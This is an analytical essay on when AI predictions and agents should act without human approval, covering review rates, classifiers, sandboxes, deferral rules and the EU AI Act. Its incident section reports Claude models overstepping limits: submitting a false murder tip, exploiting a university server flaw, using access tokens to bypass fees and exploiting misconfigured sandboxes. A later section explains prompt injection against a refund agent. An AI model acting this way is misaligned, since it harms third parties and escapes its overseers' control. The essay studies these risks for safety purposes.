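Many users turned these requests off as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions when they had used it fewer than 50 times, and in over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

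Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems right, but it understates the change. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, these users moved from level 5, where the computer acts only with approval, to about level 7, where it acts and then informs them. An interruption can stop only what the agent hasn't done yet. People also interrupted for reasons other than safety. In 32% of cases they were adding technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

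Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and couldn't see everything the companies do. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), probably in part because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

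People may approve an agent's request without thinking about it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are presumably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. They can compare a plan with what they wanted, which they often can't do with a single technical command.

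An experiment gives a better measure. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to do programming work with the agent, without telling them what it was studying. Partway through each session, it replaced one of the agent's requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 89.6%.

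If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people as careful as these testers would have to read about 7,400 requests to stop one dangerous command. At five seconds each, that would take about ten hours. Programmers might be more careful with their own files than paid testers are in an artificial project. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Its announcement doesn't report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, which a company would also need to know to judge a reviewer.

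Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

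The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Limits outside the model

Willison prefers limits that hold however badly the model judges. The shop can let its refund agent pay up to $100 per refund, only to the card the customer used, and block it from cancelling orders. The payment system enforces these limits, so an agent that wrongly tries to send $5,000 to a stranger gets an error message. The shop also needs a cap on the daily total, because 5,000 wrong refunds of $100 would cost half a million dollars. Knight Capital needed a cap on its exposure for the same reason.

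A sandbox is an environment in which an agent can work without reaching anything outside it. The shop might first run the agent on a copy of its order system, where refunds move no money. This protects the shop only if the sandbox isolates the agent as fully as staff think it does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of records from recent internal tests. Among tests run inside the company's sandbox tools, the search found no case of a model breaking out, but it found several sandboxes that staff had set up wrongly, and models had made use of the mistakes. None of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere. The company has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

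Making actions reversible gives people more time to catch mistakes. The shop could hold each refund for 24 hours so that an employee can cancel a bad one the next morning. The customer would wait a day longer, and an employee would still have to check the refunds. An apology or a promise is harder to take back once the customer has read it.

### What Anthropic disclosed in October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what Claude models did on other people's websites during tests and the company's own work. Anthropic sorted the cases into four categories and called their real-world impact minimal.

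In the best-known case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case", as ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the tip mentioned someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

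The tip did little damage, because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to police. But Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

An advisory version of Claude could have written the same words as an example on an employee's screen. The police would have received them only if the employee had sent in invented evidence about a murder, which hardly anyone would do by accident. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the invention was harmless until the model submitted it. The instructions had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. A list of forbidden actions will probably always have gaps like this, so a list of permitted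 actions would have been safer.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a similar case where a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping first. A model that only gave advice couldn't have caused this harm either, unless a person then submitted the completed forms.

Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, couldn't reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a flaw in the university's software and used the flaw to run commands on the server. If it had only been advising a scientist, it might have described the flaw and suggested the commands. A scientist who understood them would probably have emailed the university instead, but one who pasted them in without reading them could have done the same thing. So advice could also have led to the harm, but only if the scientist was careless or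 dishonest.

Advice could most easily have led to the same harm in the cases involving restricted data. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. It also used tokens from the settings of a local government's property map to send requests directly to the server. If Claude had instead written a download program for the researcher to run, the token would have been in the code, and a researcher who just wanted the statistics could easily have run the program without noticing the token.

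In the remaining category, models used URL shorteners to get around limits on their page-fetching tool. A model that only gave advice and had no such tool would have had no limit to get around. The practical harm seems small, though *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the operator of one of these services contacted Anthropic.

Anthropic describes most of these cases as "persistence": Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In advisory use, the person meets the obstacle and can pay the fee or give up. An agent must either stop or look for another way, and a model that is good at solving problems will often find one.

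As Rijo points out, the report doesn't state how many incidents there were or how many records the company checked, so outsiders can't calculate how common they are. Anthropic considers them much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. No person had to approve what it did there. If Claude could only have suggested the same steps to a person, it wouldn't have reached anyone's systems until that person acted.

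After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Text that gives orders

None of these incidents involved an attacker, but agents also read text written by other people, some of whom may want to redirect them. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working with as one stream of text, and has to work out which parts are instructions. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, calls the failure to separate instructions from other text "instruction boundary collapse". An attack that exploits this failure is called a prompt injection.

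Suppose the email about the kettle also contains an instruction for the shop's software to send the refund to a different account. A model may treat this as part of its task, whereas an employee would recognise it as a strange thing for a customer to write.

Text that redirects an agent can change the task itself, so the attacker may be able to make the agent do anything it has permission to do. An applicant who games a credit score by borrowing money from a cousin changes one input, and the most they can get is a better score, because the scoring software only produces a number.

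If the shop's model only drafts replies, the hostile sentence produces an odd draft, and an employee has a chance to notice the new account number, though a careless one may still pay. An agent may send the money before anyone sees the email. If it read the customer database earlier in the day, it could also send parts of that to the attacker. Xu and colleagues explain that when an agent keeps earlier text in its context and uses tools over many steps, a small compromise can grow until the whole task fails.

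Defences seem to have improved a lot. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks of this kind, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded in a comparable mode and 19% succeeded with no automatic review. OpenAI has since changed its review system, so its current figure may differ.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But the attempts were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, and if each scenario counts only once, the limit is about 4%. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined criminal could practise on the current one. Willison wants more confirmation from independent testers, and doubts that any such check could catch a harmful program that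 the agent installs because a project's instructions list it as a normal step.

### Can AI be kept to advice?

If acting causes many of these problems, one response is to build AI that only advises. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. A very powerful AI could likewise calculate which action would best achieve a goal, then show the answer and the reasoning behind it. Karnofsky called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out the action.

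Nick Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this works for ordinary software because programmers already know roughly what a solution looks like. A powerful tool would have to search for solutions nobody had thought of, and might find one that meets the request in a way nobody wanted. In an experiment he cites, an automated search was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. Bostrom also worried that a sophisticated enough search process might itself start to make plans, for example to get more computing power.

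A tool selects answers for their truth, whatever the user will do with them, while an agent selects actions for their effects. However, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can still have an incentive to influence events. The difference between tools and agents also matters much less when someone asks a tool for a plan and follows it without reading it. For example, an engineer who asks a tool for a robot's control program and loads it without checking it has in effect built an agent.

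Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that agents will outcompete tools even if tools are safer. A company that waits for a person to approve every step will be slower than one that doesn't. Agents should also become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem.

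Events since then have given all three some support. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas in spring 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. An advisory system whose final output is only a probability can therefore be extremely useful, as Karnofsky expected. But AI forecasters typically search for news before they answer, so they already act as agents when they gather information, which is part of what Gwern predicted.

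Gwern's economic argument looks stronger still. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though they may already have been more productive before adopting it. Users began turning off approvals long before the company turned them off by default. But in early 2026, Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions by agents built on its models, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Programmers can usually test code and restore an old version, so they lose less by letting an agent act. The economic pressure to let agents act may be weaker where mistakes are permanent.

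Bostrom's objection applies to the university server case, where a model pursued a harmless scientific goal in a way that nobody had intended. If it had only proposed its plan, the outcome would have depended on whether the scientist read the proposal properly. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, 86% approved a dangerous command that was shown to them, so human review may not be a reliable safeguard.

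AI companies now disagree publicly about how much AI should decide on its own. In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, while the heads of OpenAI and of Meta's AI work spoke in favour of keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek.

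### A predictor that guards an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) revives the idea of a purely advisory system. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and doesn't act in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would answer questions by weighing those theories, and would give a probability instead of a confident guess when the theories disagree. Ordinary language models learn to imitate and please people, which Bengio and colleagues think is how the models can pick up goals.

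In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to build such a system. In January 2026 it announced a board that included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Bengio said in an interview that LawZero's work had made him much more optimistic about finding a technical solution. His optimism is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that a Scientist AI can match ordinary models.

Bengio and colleagues take Gwern's objection seriously. They expect companies to keep building agents, so they suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and a program would block the action if that probability were too high. Auto mode already has a classifier in a similar role, though the classifier is not a Scientist AI.

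A guardrail of this kind is an executive use of a prediction, even though the predictor never acts. It has an advantage over a bare agent because it restores a separate decision rule that people can read and change. Suppose blocking a harmless action costs $1 in delay, and letting a harmful one through costs $10,000. By the break-even formula, the program should block any action with a probability of harm above about 0.01%.

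To set a threshold there, the developers need to know that actions with an estimated 0.01% chance of harm do harm about once in 10,000 times. Even 100,000 such actions would produce only about ten harmful ones, so checking the forecasts would take a very large number of cases. The guardrail would also create selective labels, because nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have done harm. Developers could run some of the blocked actions in a sandbox, but that can't show how a real customer or police department would have responded.

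## What must be shown before a prediction is allowed to act?

To justify a guardrail, its developers would need to know whether its forecasts of harm are calibrated and whether outcomes improve when a program acts on them. The same applies to a lender or a hospital. Before removing people from the process, either institution can turn each failure described so far into a requirement and test whether the system meets it.

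| What can go wrong | What the institution should show | A possible test | Does advice need it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on an accurate forecast makes outcomes worse | Higher policy value than the current process | Randomly assign cases to the rule or the current process, and compare outcomes | Yes |
| Nobody learns about the cases that the rule refuses | A random share of cases in which the software departs from the rule | Check that the share includes every kind of case the rule refuses | Yes, unless people often override the model |
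| People exploit the rule | Results that hold up when people know the rule and can profit from it | Pay testers to beat it, and make a few binding offers | Yes, though a reader may notice odd cases |
| A fault spreads before anyone notices | Limits on speed, number of actions and total amount, enforced outside the model | Introduce a fault into a copy of the system and measure the damage before the limits stop it | Usually not, because the process waits for a person |
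| A good rule stops working | A stopping rule that names the trigger, the person responsible and the process that takes over | Rehearse the switch back to human decisions | Yes |
| A wrong decision stands | A route of appeal to someone who can consider new facts and reverse the decision | Appeal against decisions known to be wrong, and record how many appeals succeed and how fast | Yes |

The more often advice changes decisions, the more evidence it needs. If loan officers switch to the model's recommendation in 95 of 100 disagreements, the lender should want nearly as much evidence as it would for an automatic rule.

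### Testing the rule in a randomised trial

To measure policy value, a lender could randomly assign applications to three groups. The software applies the rule in the first group, officers decide with the score in the second, and officers decide without it in the third. The lender then compares profit per application, not per loan, because profit per loan can be high under a rule that refuses nearly everyone. The car-loan experiment had no group in which underwriters saw the software's estimate.

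Such trials have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two rates close to *p*, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

cases. Detecting the fall in defaults from 23.5% to 21.9% in the car-loan experiment would take about 11,000 loans in each group. A hospital that wanted to detect a fall in a rare complication from 0.2% to 0.1% would need about 24,000 patients in each.

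A small trial can also miss performativity and gaming. If the rule decides 5% of applications, few people will learn how to game it, and house prices will hardly react to a company that makes a few dozen offers. The institution can partly solve this by randomising whole branches or towns, as the Saudi sepsis trial did with hospital wards.

Managers will want to look at the results before the trial ends. If they test for a significant difference ten times during the trial, they have about a 19% chance of finding one when none exists. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) presents a method that allows continuous monitoring without this problem. The method can help end a trial early, but it assumes that policy values stay the same over time, so it isn't designed to detect that a rule has begun to fail in a recession. The lender needs a separate check on recent cases for that.

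### Estimating policy value from past decisions

Trials are slow, so institutions often try to estimate a new rule's value from decisions they made under an old one. This is called off-policy evaluation. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) describes two main approaches, reweighting and imputation.

Reweighting makes each past case stand in for similar cases that the old policy handled differently. Suppose a lender approved a random 10% of 200 applicants just above its cut-off, so 20 of them got loans, and 3 defaulted. To estimate what would happen if a new rule approved all 200, the lender counts each loan ten times, which gives 30 defaults. In general, the weight on a past outcome is

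probability that the new rule takes the action / probability that the old policy took it.

If the old policy approved only 0.5% of these applicants, it would have made about one loan. The lender would count that loan 200 times and estimate either no defaults or 200. The estimate would be right on average but far too noisy to use, and more data would improve it. If the old policy approved none of them, the weight would be 1/0 and there would be no loans to apply it to, so more years of the same policy would not help. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) calls weighting in this situation "unidentified rather than merely noisy".

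Imputation uses a model to fill in the missing outcomes, as lenders do in reject inference. It always produces a number, but if the lender has never lent to anyone above a 12% predicted risk, the number for applicants at 15% depends on the assumption that the pattern below 12% continues. Many curves fit the known loans equally well but give different predictions for applicants above 12%.

Khan and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead. Suppose 12% of borrowers at the cut-off default, and the lender assumes that the true default rate changes by at most 2 percentage points for each point of predicted risk. The true rate for applicants with a predicted risk of 15% is then between 6% and 18%. If the lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $733 on a default, its average result on these loans would be between a $50 gain and a $50 loss. This range doesn't settle whether to lend, but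 it accurately reflects what the records contain. The lender can also try stricter and looser assumptions to see how much the range depends on them.

Another common response is to drop the cases that the old policy never covered. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this changes the population under study, which defeats the purpose if the dropped cases are the ones the institution wants to know about.

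*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a more cautious method, which considers every pattern of outcomes that fits the data and the assumptions, then chooses the rule that does best in the worst case. They applied it to a bail score in Dane County, Wisconsin, which uses a fixed formula to turn facts about an arrested person into a recommendation. When they assumed that a violent crime was very harmful, the method kept the existing way of scoring that risk. It also kept the existing recommendation rule, because the data were too noisy to justify a change. This limits the chance of making things worse, but it also preserves whatever rule the county started with.

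Deciding some cases at random avoids much of this trouble later. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that if an institution has no idea which rule it will want to evaluate or which actions work, choosing among all actions with equal probability is the best protection against the worst case. This would be a very bad way to lend, but an institution that knows something about likely outcomes or future rules can do better. For example, a lender that expects to move its cut-off from 12% to 15% can make most of its random approvals between those values.

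### Which cases are worth reviewing?

Even a rule that passes a trial need not handle every case. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *r* the error rate that remains after a person reviews its output, *L* the loss from an error and *k* the cost of a review. Acting automatically costs *eL* per case on average, and reviewing first costs *rL* + *k*. Automation is therefore cheaper when

(*e* − *r*)*L* < *k*.

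If *e* is 2%, *r* is 1% and a review costs $5, review prevents one error per 100 cases on average, so it pays for itself only when an error costs more than $500. The shop should therefore let its agent refund an $80 kettle without review, while the lender that loses $733 on a default should have someone check its approvals. If review adds at least as many errors as it removes, *r* is at least as high as *e*, and automation is cheaper under the formula however much an error costs.

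The result depends on whose losses count. A lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower forgoes $100, so a $5 review is not worthwhile if the lender counts only its own loss. If the borrower also loses a $1,000 deposit on a house as a result, the total loss is $1,100 and the review is worth more than twice its cost. The formula also adds up losses case by case, so it doesn't account for a fault that hits thousands of cases at once. An institution still needs limits on speed and size for cases that fall below the threshold.

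Error rates also differ between cases. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and an algorithm on about 4%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of them and many on a small number of others. The best division of the work, with the algorithm reading some photographs alone and doctors reading the rest, had an error rate of about 3.5%. Part of the improvement came from extra human effort, because leaving the easy photographs to the algorithm allowed several doctors to look at each of the others.

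### Abstention and deferral

To divide the work, the software has to identify the cases it should not decide. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain, or give no answer. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *c* for abstaining, it should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the classifier answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, "no" when it is below 0.2, and otherwise abstains.

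If a review costs $5 and an error costs $500, *c* is 1%, so the software should act only when it is at least 99% sure. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes Chow's rule as the special case in which whoever takes over is always right. If the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time, handing over a case gains less, so the software should act when it is at least 98% sure.

Learning to defer also accounts for which cases the reviewer is good at. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a model together with a rule for when to hand a case to a particular expert. Suppose a loan model has 85% confidence in its prediction for a self-employed applicant, and officers judge such applicants correctly 80% of the time. For a salaried applicant, the model has 95% confidence, and officers are right 99% of the time. A rule based only on the model's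 confidence would send the self-employed applicant to an officer. A rule that compares the model's error rate with the officers' would leave that case to the model and send the salaried applicant to an officer, provided an error costs more than $125.

However, the reviewer's error rate can change when the division of work changes. Officers who receive only the hardest files may take more care, or get tired. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, criticise earlier methods for ignoring such reactions. In their online experiment, people judged whether statements were true with help from GPT-4o. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on those cases added almost nothing. When the researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of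 mid-2026, the best division of work was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This result may not extend to lending, because the people and the AI in the experiment judged the same statement, while a loan officer can get more information by telephoning an employer.

#### Where uncertainty estimates fail

A model's stated confidence can be wrong, so an institution should use cases with known answers to choose the confidence threshold for acting on a prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that counts the errors among the answers the model would have given at each possible threshold. The method adds a margin for chance to get an upper limit on the error rate, then picks the most permissive threshold whose limit is within a target. If the target is 1% and a threshold lets through 1,000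 answers, 4 errors give a limit of about 0.9%, so the threshold passes. With 5 errors, the limit is just above 1% and the threshold fails.

This controls the average error rate on cases like those in the test. The average could be 1% even if the error rate is 10% in a group that makes up a tenth of the cases. The guarantee can also fail when conditions change, as they did for car lenders in the pandemic, or when applicants learn what raises the model's confidence. No threshold helps if the model lacks a fact that nothing in its input points to, such as a kidney problem that the patient forgot to mention.

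Training that makes language models better at solving problems can also make them worse at declining to answer. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) reports that Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on unanswerable questions and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention performance by 24% on average. Training models to abstain has had mixed results. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), most of the apparent benefit comes from better answers, not better choices about when to abstain.

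A separate check may work better. For tax questions with contradictory facts, *Solving versus Verifying* ran a second request alongside the first, asking only whether the facts contradicted each other. If it found a contradiction, the program withheld the answer. This restored abstention in 70–83% of cases and reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by at most 5.1 percentage points.

### Handing over in stages

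A staged handover moves a model from advice to action in steps. Five steps cover most of the distance:

1. **Silent running.** The model makes predictions that nobody sees, and the institution compares them with what people decided and what happened.
2. **Advice.** People see the prediction and decide for themselves.
3. **Action after review.** The software prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves.
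4. **Action with later audit.** The software acts, and a person checks every case afterwards.
5. **Sampling.** The software acts, and people check a random share of cases.

Advisory use becomes executive use between steps 3 and 4, so that is the best place for a randomised trial. The institution can let the software act at once on half of the cases and make it wait for approval on the other half. Utah's prescription pilot starts at step 3. Silent running is easy to skip because it brings no immediate benefit, but it is the only step at which people's decisions are certain to be independent of the model's.

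#### How many cases are enough?

If serious errors occur independently at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record. After 250 reviewed cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, the software would make about 600 serious errors in 50,000 cases.

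| Highest error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no serious error | Cases needed if one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

These figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 250 cases is consistent with a serious error rate of 2.4%, or 1,200 errors in 50,000 cases. Some harms also take months to appear, so reviewers cannot find them on the day.

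Sampling is slower still at finding a new fault. Suppose the software renews 50,000 prescriptions a year, or about 4,170 a month, and doctors check 5% of them. A faulty update that harms 1% of patients would affect about 42 people in its first month. The monthly sample of about 208 cases would have a one in eight chance of missing all of them. An institution should therefore return to checking every case for a while after any important change to the model.

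#### Why agreement can mislead

Reviewers' rate of agreement with a model can overstate its accuracy, but institutions often judge models this way because they can count agreement immediately. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and its reviewers question half of the wrong recommendations and none of the right ones. They agree with it 95% of the time, which would meet the standard Utah sets for some of its newer pilots. If they approved every recommendation, the agreement rate would be 100%.

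Showing a judge a model's recommendations can increase agreement with them without improving accuracy. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County in which a judge saw a bail score's recommendation in a random half of 1,891 hearings. The score recommended either cash bail or release on a signature, with no deposit. The judge agreed with it in 75.5% of cases when the recommendation was visible and 69.9% when it was hidden, but was no more accurate at predicting who would miss court or commit a crime.

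The same trial shows why evidence that a score is safe as advice shouldn't be used to justify letting it decide. Showing the judge the score did no measurable harm to the judge's accuracy. The trial gives only a range for how the score would have performed alone, but the range is narrow enough to show that it would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime. In cases where the judge couldn't see the score, it recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge imposed cash bail 25.2% of the time. When the score was used as advice, the judge corrected its excess severity by often ignoring it. This was one judge in one county, but evidence from advisory use could mislead in the same way wherever people quietly correct a model's mistakes.

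The provisional decisions reviewers make before they see the recommendation are better evidence. An institution can also slip cases with known errors into the queue, as the firm that tested Claude Code's users did. The share of these errors that reviewers catch helps show how far a clean record can be trusted.

### Where the EU AI Act draws the line

The EU's AI Act regulates AI most heavily when it is "high-risk". One route into that category is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's published text, exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

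- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by type
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing documents

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation or reliability. A model that estimates a person's risk of default does this, so it is high-risk whether it advises an officer or automatically refuses the applicant.

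The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A provider can't escape the high-risk category just by requiring a person to take part. Software that shows an official the relevant law may count as preparatory, but not software that recommends a decision in the particular case. The Commission would also assess linked components, including AI agents that work together, as one system, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a decision into small procedural steps. The draft is not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

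The Act therefore separates software that influences a decision from software that does not, and puts influential advice in the same category as automatic action. This is sensible because people often follow advice. But a lender that dismisses its loan officers and lets the score decide stays in the same category, so the classification alone gives no one a reason to ask for new evidence.

The duty of human oversight partly fills this gap. *Article 14* requires oversight that suits the system's risks and autonomy. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives recommendations. But the article sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch, and it generally doesn't require anyone to approve individual decisions. The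 exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this as disproportionate for police, border or asylum work.

*Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, so it also applies when the system only advises. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge a wrong decision without such an explanation. However, Article 86 doesn't provide a full route of appeal, because it doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision.

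Most of this is not yet in force. The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the postponement covers the classification rules and the oversight duty but not the right in Article 86. It is unclear how useful that right will be before December 2027, since it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system.

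### Do strict tests protect worse human decisions?

Loan officers and doctors never had to pass a randomised trial before making decisions. If software must meet a standard that people do not, institutions will keep using people even where software does better. At the error rates that Raghu and colleagues report, a clinic that reads 100,000 eye photographs a year would make about 1,500 more mistakes for every year it delayed full automation. The cautious method that kept Dane County's existing rule has the same bias, because it treats the status quo as safe regardless of how good it is.

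The best answer is to test both the software's decision rule and the human process in a trial. Policy value is a comparison between the two, so the software has to do better than people but doesn't have to be perfect. The software decides half of the cases from the start, which halves any harm from delaying its use. The stopping rule should also apply to both halves, so that the institution ends the human half early if the software is clearly better.

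Some extra caution about software is still reasonable, because one fault can affect many cases at once. Raghu and colleagues account for this by weighting the algorithm's errors more heavily than human ones. Even with a heavy weight, they found that the clinic should automate a large share of the photographs, because the algorithm could identify many on which it made no errors. Its true error rate on those photographs may be above zero, but its record is much better than the doctors'.

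The objection is hardest to answer for very rare harms. A small clinic may never see the 30,000 cases it would need to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, and it has no such evidence about its own doctors either. It could pool its results with other clinics and limit automatic action to reversible decisions until it has enough evidence. It should also compare the software with the care patients would otherwise get. In the eye-screening trial, most of the young people referred to a specialist had no exam within six months.
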